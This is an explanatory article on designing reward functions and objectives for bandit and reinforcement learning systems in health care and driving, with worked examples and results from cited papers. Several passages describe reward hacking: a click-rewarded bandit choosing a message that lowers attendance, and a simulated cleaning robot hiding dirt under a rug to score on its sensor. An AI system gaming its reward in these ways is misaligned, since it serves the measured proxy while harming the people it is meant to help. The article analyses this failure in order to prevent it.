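# Choosing the objective for bandit and reinforcement learning systems in high-stakes use

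## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the role of the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards from later actions. Bandit algorithms are the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Charities, medical researchers and online marketplaces already use such systems for decisions such as which mother to phone this week or whether to send an alert to a patient's phone as they arrive at a restaurant.

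The system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Someone has to choose the reward function, the formula that produces the numerical reward. Apart from hard limits on its actions, this formula is the system's only information about what patients, drivers or agencies want. Their wishes make up the true objective, whether or not anyone can write it down. The formula given to the system is called the specified reward, and the learning algorithm optimizes only that.

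### Four models of a decision

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options ("arms") whose average rewards are unknown in advance. Each round, the system picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Kilkari, an Indian government programme, places weekly recorded calls about maternal health to more than 10 million registered mothers, but many go unanswered. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) treated seven time slots as the arms and an answered call as the reward, and pooled data across mothers with similar habits. In a field trial with about 6,500 mothers in each group, those who stayed in the programme answered 46.3% of calls under the bandit's schedule and 44.8% under random timing. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

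To learn that a mother answers in the evening, the system has to call her at other times and get no answer. Exploration means trying options of uncertain value, while exploitation means using the best option found so far. Exploration can harm mothers in Kilkari, because one who listens to less than a quarter of her messages for six weeks in a row can lose her place in the programme. The team therefore chose a version of the algorithm that does not need a long opening phase of random calls.

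A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation when it chooses. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, uses one to decide whether to send a notification when a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. The context includes the time of day, the weather and whether the person has opened the study's app in the past week. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise, although the investigators' goal is for the person to choose food with less salt (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). The algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for the average reward of each option, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide distribution, so the algorithm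 still chooses it occasionally.

The usual yardstick for a bandit is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best action from the start. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, write r\*(x, a) for the average outcome of action a in context x, and define regret over T rounds as

Σₜ [ maxₐ r\*(xₜ, a) − r\*(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where aₜ is the action actually taken. In their setting the system sees a cheap early signal first and must pay to observe the outcome that matters, and they tie r\* to the costly outcome. A system can have no regret at all on the early signal and a great deal on the outcome behind it.

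In a Markov decision process, unlike in these two kinds of bandit, an action can affect later states. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the five standard components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state given the present state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ. In driving, for example, the state covers the positions and speeds of the car and everything near it, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and a lane change now affects which gaps are open ten seconds later. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, and with discounting, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

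The discount factor γ is part of the objective, not just a technical setting, because it can change which outcome is preferred. Suppose a system can receive one unit of reward now or two units ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, about 0.70, so the immediate reward is preferred. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth about 1.20 and is preferred instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair that together rank courses of events.

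A restless bandit is a model for sharing a few interventions among many people whose condition changes whether or not anyone intervenes. It treats each person as a small Markov decision process, and these processes are linked by a shared budget for interventions. The best-documented case is SAHELI, which schedules live calls from health workers for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports 200,000 enrolled mothers and 1,000 live calls a week. In the model described in *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a mother's state is "engaging" in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The reward is 1 when she is engaging and 0 when she is not. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted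 total reward over all N mothers with at most K calls a week.

Solving that exactly is intractable at this size, so SAHELI ranks mothers by the Whittle index, which is the smallest subsidy for not calling a mother that would make a planner indifferent between calling her and not calling her. The index is high for mothers whose listening a call is expected to change a lot, and near zero for those who will listen anyway or whom no call will bring back. A mother's need affects her rank only through the expected effect of a call on her listening. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 mothers, the method cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32% compared with no live calls (p = 0.044). Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that SAHELI did better than rotation was weaker (p = 0.098).

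### Step, course of events, policy

It helps to keep three quantities apart, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do. R is the reward for a single step. G is the utility of a whole course of events, such as one complete drive; in reinforcement learning it is the return, the sum of the Rs. J is the performance of a policy, defined as the expected value of G over all the drives the policy would produce:

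G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and J(π) = E[G(τ)],

where τ is the course of events and π the policy. Learning algorithms try to raise J. Programmers usually write R.

Stakeholders can judge G. A passenger or regulator who sees two complete drives can often tell which was better, because they know whether the car arrived, how long it took and whether it hit anything. The same people would have no basis for deciding how many points a car should lose for each second it spends half a metre from the middle of the lane. Nobody can observe J directly, because it is an average over drives that have mostly not happened yet. In practice, it is estimated by the mean of G over a sample of drives. Knox and colleagues do most of their analysis at the level of G because they find its consequences easier to see. They admit that this judgement is subjective, but it seems right for anyone who has to consult non-specialists.

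The distinction between R and G is easy to miss in a bandit, because they are the same number when the course of events is one message to one patient. But the patient's treatment continues after the message, and whoever sets up the bandit has decided, perhaps without noticing, to leave the rest of it out of what the bandit learns from.

### Two messages

Suppose a clinic can send one of two reminders. Message X gets clicks from 20% of patients and attendance from 5%, while message Y gets clicks from 12% and attendance from 8%. A bandit rewarded for clicks settles on X, and one rewarded for attendance settles on Y. Each has correctly learned which message maximizes its reward, so more data only reinforces the click-trained bandit's choice of X. Once it sends only X, each message adds no regret in clicks but 0.03 in attendance, or 300 more missed appointments for every 10,000 messages. This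 is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a system gains specified reward while doing worse on the true objective.

The obvious repair is to reward both. Let the reward be click + w × attendance, so that w is the number of clicks one attendance is worth. The average rewards are then

X: 0.20 + 0.05w
Y: 0.12 + 0.08w

and they are equal when 0.08 = 0.03w, at w = 0.08/0.03, or about 2.7. A team that sets w = 2 has declared attendance twice as important as a click and still gets X (0.30 against 0.28). At w = 3 it gets Y (0.36 against 0.35). Any weight above 2.7 ranks these two messages correctly, so a reward can be wrong as a description of what the clinic values and do no harm. The safety depends on the menu, though. Add a sensational message Z with 45% clicks and 6% attendance, and even w = 10 prefers Z to Y, by 1.05 to 0.92.

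A clinic might still reward clicks because they arrive within minutes and are more common than attendance. A conventional significance test needs roughly 330 patients per message to detect the difference in clicks and about 1,060 to detect the difference in attendance. To measure attendance, the clinic also has to wait for every appointment date to pass.

Something close to this example has happened. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that chose among about five push notifications for a large online marketplace. The business wanted conversions, such as bookings, within 30 days, but the bandit's reward was a signal from the same day. Users who produced the signal were more likely to convert. Across the messages, however, the rank correlation between average reward and average conversion was about −0.8, so the reward tended to favour messages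 with lower conversion rates. Widening the time window flipped the sign of the correlation. The case is more a warning sign than a finding because it rests on about five messages and a single split of the data, and the company's researchers call it an anecdote.

The two correlations can disagree even when the data are correct. Suppose that of 100 patients who receive message X, 20 click and 3 of those attend, while 2 of the other 80 attend. Of 100 who receive message Y, 12 click and 4 of those attend, while 4 of the other 88 attend. Under either message, patients who click are much more likely to attend than those who don't, yet X gets more clicks and fewer attended appointments (5, compared with 8 for Y). An analyst who checks only whether individual patients' clicks predict their attendance will wrongly approve clicks as the reward.

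### Why a simple bandit needs a more careful reward

In a Markov decision process an action has two kinds of value: the reward it brings now and the value of the state it leads to. Sending a message is worthwhile when the immediate gain exceeds what it costs in future value. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, write that cost as

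E[V\*(s′) | no message] − E[V\*(s′) | message],

where V\* is the best return obtainable from the next state s′. In a pure contextual bandit this difference is always zero, because the model assumes that actions do not affect later states. Say a reminder raises today's chance of attendance by 3 percentage points but irritates the patient enough to cost 5 points over the following months. A method with an accurate model of the whole process holds the message back. A bandit sends it, and sends the next one too.

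Designers of a bandit have to add a penalty to its reward for any harm that arrives later. In the tooth-brushing trial, for instance, they subtracted a penalty for sending too many messages. With full reinforcement learning, designers can reward the outcome itself and let the algorithm learn how to reach it, but this takes more data. Trella and colleagues expected the data from each user to be too sparse and noisy to estimate how each message changes later behaviour, and they judged bandits more stable to run unattended. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) points out that bandits do well where today's action has little influence on tomorrow's context. They are poorly suited to sending repeated reminders to someone who is tiring of them.

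Delayed rewards are a separate problem. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) distinguishes a reward that takes weeks to observe from an action that changes how the same user responds later. Early signals that predict the final outcome can help with the delay, but they don't help when the system is wearing the user out, unless they also reflect that fatigue.

### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes when the system acts on real people or property and its errors cause serious loss, are hard to reverse, or take full effect before anyone can correct the system. In a simulator, a bad reward function wastes an afternoon of work. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real-world systems often have no simulator, that all the training data come from the live system, and that exploratory actions "do not come for free".

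Observations are also few. Participants in LowSalt4Life 2 were expected to reach a shop or restaurant two to four times a week, which gives about 17 to 35 yes-or-no results per person in the two months before the first policy update. Investigators who find a flaw in the reward in week three may also have to leave it in place until the trial ends. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call design decisions in a pre-registered clinical trial a "one-way door", because altering the algorithm midway puts the trial's validity at risk.

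*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require, so choosing a drug dose in intensive care requires far more evidence than sending a text message. Actions that are harmless individually can still add up to unfair treatment, as when a policy skips calls to the same group every week.

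### The choices in any objective

Whoever specifies an objective makes five choices, and leaving one to a software default is still a way of making it.

- What the system measures. Kilkari's scheduler counts answered calls, SAHELI counts weeks with more than 30 seconds of listening, and LowSalt4Life 2 counts opened apps. All three are things a phone network or an app records without asking anyone.
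- Over what period. This covers the window for observing the reward (30 minutes, one day, a month) and the discount factor. In the marketplace case a change of window reversed the ranking of the messages.
- For whom. An average over users can rise while the worst-served lose. The guidelines by Trella and colleagues suggest also reporting the 25th percentile of users' average rewards, which shows how people in the bottom quarter fare.
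- How the parts combine. The weight w in the clinic's reward is one such choice, and a driving reward needs many more, for time, comfort, fuel, the law and the safety of people outside the car.
- What is forbidden. SAHELI cannot exceed K calls a week however much engagement another call would bring. Zhao wants hard clinical exclusions handled in the same spirit, as limits and not merely as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can trade a penalty away if the gain elsewhere is big enough.

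## What a single number can and cannot express

Except for what the designers forbid outright, all of these choices end up in one number per step. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, claimed in 2004 that one number is always enough. His claim, known as the reward hypothesis, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". Michael Littman has taught it in the same words. A scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers.

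The reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If this is true, a team whose system pursues the wrong goal can look for a better reward. Otherwise, some goals need a different kind of objective, and tuning the reward won't be enough to capture them.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made the hypothesis precise enough to prove or refute. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of events or a gamble over several, such as a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of relapse. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward function and discount factor rank policies exactly as the goal does. They proved that this happens if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the axioms John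 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximizing an expected score.

Completeness means that for any two gambles A and B, the designers consider A at least as good as B (written A ≽ B), B at least as good as A, or both. Suppose a palliative care team has to rank a policy that gives patients six drowsy months against one that gives them four clear-headed months. If the team considers the policies equally good, adding one good day to either should make it the better one. If the extra day doesn't make a difference, the team has no ranking, which is different from a tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values. A system with a reward function will still pick one of the two policies, based on a number that nobody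 on the team agreed to.

Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A clinician who breaks this rule is probably confused, but a committee can break it even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three doctors rank three treatments as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each treatment a single score cannot reproduce these majority preferences, so the committee needs another way to combine its members' views, such as a welfare function.

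Independence means that mixing two options with the same third possibility doesn't change which is better. For any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

A hospital with one ventilator and two equally sick patients, Ana and Ben, is a hard case for the independence axiom. If giving the ventilator to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, the axiom implies that tossing a coin is as good as either. Many people think the toss is better because it is fair. The designers can keep the axiom by counting "Ben got it in a fair draw" and "Ben got it because a doctor picked him" as different outcomes. The reward then has to depend on how the hospital chose as well as on who got the ventilator.

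Continuity means that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is as good as B. For a car, let A be arriving a minute early, B arriving on time, and C killing a pedestrian. Continuity implies that some chance of C is small enough to accept in order to arrive a minute early. The axiom is hard to reject for risks that come with all driving, because a car that gave absolute priority to avoiding any risk of death could never drive. Any reward function for driving implies an acceptable level of risk, whether or not its author worked it out. The axiom is much less plausible for acts that a profession rules out, such as operating on a patient who has refused consent.

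These four conditions are enough to assign a number, the quantity G from the previous section, to a whole course of events. They don't yet give a reward for each step. One could define a step's reward as the change in G when that step is added to the history, but that reward could depend on everything since the start, so computing it could require remembering the whole history. Nearly all algorithms assume a simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

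Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of the resulting score u, it amounts to

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the course of events that begins with step t and continues as h. The opening step can add a fixed amount, and it can shrink the importance of what follows, but it cannot reverse the order of what follows. Drug interactions break this condition. Suppose drug D works better than a placebo but is dangerous within a day of drug E. Once the patient has taken E, the placebo is better, and no γ between 0 and 1 can turn the order round. The remedy is to record in the patient's state whether E is still in the blood, so that giving D with E present and giving D without it become different steps.

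The theorem covers less than it appears to, because it allows the discount factor γ(t) to vary from step to step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning uses a constant discount factor, a case the proof doesn't cover. Another familiar objection is that people's actual choices depart from this model of rationality, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This reply protects the theorem but does little to help a team whose only evidence about the goal is how people choose.

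### A task that no Markov reward captures

A year earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had started from tasks instead of axioms. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning system, Bob, through a reward function alone. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with everything outside the set unacceptable;
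- a partial ordering of policies, in which she might mark some as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and not compare the rest;
- a partial ordering of courses of events of a fixed length, for example that reaching the goal safely within 30 steps is best and reaching a halfway point within 20 is next best.

For each form, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. A nursing version is easy to check by hand. A patient gets one injection in the morning and one in the evening, each in the left or the right arm, and the rule is to use both arms. Suppose the state records only whether it is morning or evening. Let m(L) and m(R) be the rewards for using the left or right arm in the morning, and e(L) and e(R) the rewards in the evening.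 The four policies earn:

left, then right: m(L) + e(R)
right, then left: m(R) + e(L)
left both times: m(L) + e(L)
right both times: m(R) + e(R)

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to m(L) + m(R) + e(L) + e(R), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only rescales the evening rewards.

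The task becomes trivial to specify once the state includes the last arm used, because a reward of −1 for repeating an arm is then enough. Many apparent limits of reward functions similarly come from what the state leaves out. A team that cannot make a reward work should check what the state is missing before giving up on rewards. Adding history to the state makes learning harder, though, because each extra piece multiplies the number of states the system has to learn about.

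Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward function can express in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and solves a system of linear inequalities for rewards that rank the acceptable policies higher.

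The algorithm runs quickly, but the designer has to know exactly how the environment responds to every action, and a hospital almost never does. A further result is that a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function that works in both, so copying a reward function from one site to another may fail.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

A reward function is one way to state an objective, and Subramani and colleagues compared 17. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They proved whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table lists six of the 17 and restates their limits as everyday goals.

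| Form of objective | What it scores | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Discounted sum of rewards for single steps | Using a different arm for each injection, if the state omits the last arm used |
| Reward machine | The same sum, but rewards can depend on a small memory of past events | Some goals for which a tiny change in the policy causes a jump in its value |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step over an unlimited future | Sparing patients a painful first month, if all later months are the same |
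| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a course of events satisfies a rule | Ranking three fixed policies as best, middle and worst where chance plays no part |
| Any score for a whole course of events | The expected value of that score | At least a 50% chance of a given outcome, with no credit for more |
| Any score for a whole policy | The policy itself | Some goals with strict priorities, where comfort only breaks ties in safety |

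Reward machines, limit averages and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other two cannot, so none of these practical options is the most expressive. The forms at the top of the hierarchy can express everything below them, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize these top forms in general. They did not study how hard each form is to optimize, which matters at least as much as expressiveness to a team choosing one. Some of their equivalences also depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as that a designer can give every possible transition its own reward function. The safest practical conclusion is that most methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward, so they will return one even when it cannot express the goal.

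### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a different claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, without a specially designed goal for each one, such as object recognition for perception or parsing for language. They argued that a system pursuing a simple reward in a rich enough environment learns perception, language and social skills because it needs them to get the reward. In a conversation AIhub published that year, an interviewer asked Sutton whether this meant that a system maximizing reward in some general setting would become generally intelligent, and he said that was "not unfair".

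Vamplew and colleagues answered in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. Subramani and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that rewards with several components are necessary, and that a scalar reward is insufficient both for developing artificial general intelligence and for aligning it with what people want.

The two sides partly address different questions, so they both agree and contradict each other less than their similar titles suggest. *Reward is enough* is mainly about where abilities come from, and it could be entirely right without settling which reward a hospital should use. A system could become very capable by maximizing a reward that nobody should have given it. The alignment half of the reply is about choosing the reward, and there the dispute depends on whether one accepts the axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality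 and energy use. They accept that a vector of rewards can express more goals than a single number can, but note that the extra goals violate at least one axiom. Someone who sees the axioms as requirements of reason will call those goals incoherent, while someone who thinks a hospital can reasonably refuse to compare two outcomes, or reasonably prefer a fair lottery, will fault the axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave the question open, and mathematics cannot settle it. The dispute matters less for most deployed systems than it seems to, because the team eventually has to choose one policy, which means ranking it above the others.

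### Vector rewards and Pareto sets

A vector reward has a separate number for each objective. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the options that no other option dominates.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) gives an example with three arms whose average rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). These could be three treatments scored on symptom relief and freedom from side effects. None dominates another, so all three are in the Pareto set. If relief has weight w and freedom from side effects has weight 1 − w, the first two treatments score w and 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. The balanced treatment scores 0.4 whatever the weight. No choice of w will therefore make the system prefer it, even if every patient needs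 at least 0.3 on both measures, which only the balanced treatment provides.

In the example, a hospital that gives each extreme treatment to half its patients averages 0.5 on both objectives, higher than the balanced treatment's 0.4, but every patient gets nothing on one of the two. Whether the balanced treatment is better therefore depends on whether the requirement applies to the average or to each patient.

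Pareto optimality is also a weak standard. The usual measure of a bandit's error with vector rewards is the largest margin by which some other arm beats the chosen one on every objective at once. By that measure, a bandit that always picks (1, 0) makes no error, and it may learn very little about the balanced arm. Elahi and colleagues therefore want the system to identify the whole Pareto set while keeping this error low, so that people can choose later from all the candidates. Someone still has to choose, but vector rewards let the team put off that decision until it knows what is achievable, which helps a lot when no one can say in advance how many headaches equal one night of good sleep.

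### Risk, and rules about time

An expected total gives the same score to a steady result and a gamble with the same average, while risk-sensitive objectives score them differently. A common risk-sensitive objective scores a policy as the mean return minus k times the variance of the return.

Bowling and colleagues describe a two-stage case in which the system first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If both random results are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the score is the mean minus k times the variance, the second policy scores higher when k is above 2 (1 against 1.5 − 0.25k). The best choice then depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward can produce this policy unless the state includes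 the running total.

The example is also a good argument against using variance, which counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. After a lucky start, the system gives up a point just to make its results more even, and no patient or driver gains from that. An objective based only on the worst outcomes is closer to what people in medicine or road safety usually mean by "risk".

Other goals are rules about the order of events. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for writing them, with operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U). A car's objectives might include G(no collision), F(arrived) and (outside junction) U (light is green). For a patient, F G(stable) means that blood pressure eventually stabilizes and stays stable. The system maximizes the probability that the sequence of events satisfies the formula. Engineers can read such a formula more easily than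 a table of weights. However, a formula is either satisfied or violated, with no measure of severity, so a scraped bumper and a ten-car pile-up violate G(no collision) equally.

Learning is a more serious problem. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, without further assumptions about the environment, a system can be confident after a finite number of trials that its policy is close to the best one only if the formula can be settled in a fixed number of steps. This includes "stable for the next two readings" but excludes "always" and "eventually" with no deadline.

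Their explanation uses a system that starts in a waiting state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p and otherwise changes nothing, while the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. The system doesn't know which is which. Given unlimited time, the right action is certain to reach the goal and the wrong one never does, so success depends on telling them apart. But the chance of seeing even one informative event in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 trials give at most about a 1% chance. For any fixed number of trials, p can be so small that the system will almost certainly see no informative event.

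An objective with no deadline can depend on events too rare to show up in training. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty, because such events are also unlikely to happen before the deadline. Discounting has a similar effect on ordinary rewards. For a real system, "no collision during this 30-minute trip" is a better objective than "no collision ever", even though the second sounds safer.

### Penalties, average limits and forbidden actions

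A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a separate limit on some cost:

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here c is the cost of a step, for example 1 for each serious side effect, and d is the highest average cost that the designers will accept. The common alternative is to fold the cost into the reward, as r − λc. The designers then choose the weight λ, and the average cost depends on the policy that the system learns. A constraint instead limits the average cost directly, without fixing λ in advance.

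Suppose a forbidden act carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and committing it once brings 12 points to each of 100 patients. The system will commit the act for a net gain of 200. A penalty of 1,201 would prevent this only until the clinic enrols one more patient, which raises the gain to 1,212. With a penalty of a million, the system would withhold any treatment that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same violation, even from patients it would help by 900 points, because the expected penalty would be 1,000. A penalty works only if its size fits every situation the system will meet. A constraint with d = 0 rules out the act however many patients would benefit.

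In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty in a toy simulation. A robot on a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that couldn't distinguish the two. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. With a penalty of 2 for hiding dirt or still holding it at the end, it hid none and delivered two of the four pieces, but was holding a third piece when the run ended. Half of each training batch in the penalized run came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement cannot be credited to the penalty alone. Osei also proved that in this grid the sensor's gain always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number hidden or still held at the end. A hard cap of K on the number hidden or held would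 therefore keep deliveries within K of the sensor's gain in every run, but the experiments did not test such a cap.

When d is above zero, the constraint has a weakness of its own. Take three treatments and a limit of 2% on serious side effects:

- Mild has a benefit of 4 and no serious side effects.
- Standard has a benefit of 5 and serious side effects in 1% of patients.
- Strong has a benefit of 9 and serious side effects in 3% of patients.

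If everyone gets the same treatment, Standard is acceptable and Strong is not. But if half the patients get Mild, the other half can have Strong. The average benefit is then 6.5 with side effects in 1.5% of patients, against 4.5 and 0.5% for Mild with Standard. Mixing both options with Mild has reversed their order, which violates the independence axiom. The continuity axiom fails as well. If another treatment has a benefit of 6 and causes side effects in exactly 2% of patients, it meets the limit and is better than Mild. But mixing it with any share of Strong breaks the limit, so no mixture of Strong and this treatment is exactly as good as Mild. Bowling and colleagues use constrained problems to make the same point about both axioms, and cite a result by Csaba Szepesvári that in general no single reward function can replace the constraint.

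The best policy for the three treatments gives Strong to two-thirds of patients and Mild to the rest, which produces a benefit of about 7.3 and side effects in exactly 2%. If a clinic set the limit to keep patients off Strong, most of them would still receive it.

An average limit also tolerates rare disasters. If the limit is one serious overdose per 1,000 treatments, a system that treats 50,000 patients a year can cause 50 overdoses and still comply. The constraint doesn't distinguish between 50 accidents that no one could have foreseen and 50 doses that any pharmacist would have stopped. Zhao warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that clinical systems may also need guardrails on single actions and a clinician with the authority to intervene. In terms of the policy, such a guardrail is

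π(a | s) = 0 for every action a that is forbidden in state s.

A ban on an action allows no exceptions, whatever the reward or the average outcome. It works only where software or a person can recognize the forbidden action before it happens, such as giving a dose above the legal maximum or a drug on the patient's allergy list. Designers of a self-driving car can't ban crashes directly, because a crash is a result of the car's actions rather than an action it selects. They can ban some of the actions that lead to crashes, such as pulling out into a gap that is too short, but they must handle the remaining risk with a penalty or a limit on its average.

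## Replacing a goal with something measurable

A system can enforce a 2% limit on serious side effects only if someone counts them, and it can reward recovery only if there is a test for whether the patient has recovered. Few goals in health care, driving or public services can be measured directly, so designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. In medicine, an early measure that stands in for a later event is called a surrogate outcome. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes.

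Construct validity is the extent to which a measure tracks the thing it stands for. A measure can fall short through measurement error, which means wrong readings of the right quantity, as when a toothbrush miscounts the seconds spent brushing. It can also be a wrong target, so that even perfect readings would describe something else. If the goal is clean teeth, brushing time is a wrong target even when the toothbrush counts it perfectly, because its owner may brush only the front teeth.

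More data reduces random measurement error but doesn't correct a wrong target. If a sensor is typically off by 10 seconds per session, and reads high as often as low, its average over 100 sessions will typically be off by about one second. But brushing time doesn't measure whether the back teeth were brushed, however many sessions are recorded. Errors that depend on the system's own actions are as harmful as a wrong target. If a toothbrush uploads a session only when the owner's phone is nearby, a message that makes people pick up their phones would raise recorded brushing even if nobody brushed for longer.

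### The toothbrushing bandit

Oralytics combines a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush with a phone app, for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, a bandit decides whether to send an encouraging message. Patients and dentists want healthy teeth, but decay usually takes longer to develop than the ten weeks each person spends in the trial. Trella and colleagues therefore chose a quality score for each brushing session as the target:

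Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap means that the bandit gains nothing by pushing people beyond three minutes.

The reward subtracts the seconds of excess pressure before applying the cap, so someone who brushes for 300 seconds and presses too hard for 100 of them scores min(300 − 100, 180) = 180, while someone who brushes gently for the recommended 120 seconds scores only 120. Capping the brushing time first, as min(B, 180) − P, would lower the first person's score to 80.

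The score also omits where people brush. The sensors can record the time spent in each part of the mouth, but only over Bluetooth and when the person is close to the docking station. In a pilot study, these data were present for about 82% of sessions, and the team judged them too unreliable to include. Veeva's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the ideal as two two-minute sessions a day, covering all four quadrants of the mouth. The team chose a narrower target that it could measure after almost every session. That seems reasonable for the learning algorithm, as long as the trial's evaluation still includes coverage.

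The bandit does not learn from Q itself. It learns from a surrogate reward, R = Q − C, where C is zero if the app sends nothing. If the app sends a message,

C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > 111] · 1[Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > 0.8].

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the person's average score over the last 14 decision times (one week), and Ā is the share of those times at which the app sent a message. Both averages give more weight to recent decision times, with the weight multiplied by 13/14 for each step back. The coefficients ξ₁ and ξ₂ express the penalty in seconds of brushing, and the team planned to set both to 100.

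The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with times above 120 seconds counted as 120. The other two thresholds reflect the research team's judgement that good brushers get annoyed if messages come more than about half the time, and that everyone does if they come more than about 80% of the time.

| Recent average score (B̄) | Recent share of messages (Ā) | Cost of another message |
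|---|---|---|
| 111 or less | 0.8 or less | 0 |
| Above 111 | 0.5 or less | 0 |
| Above 111 | Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 100 |
| 111 or less | Above 0.8 | 100 |
| Above 111 | Above 0.8 | 200 |

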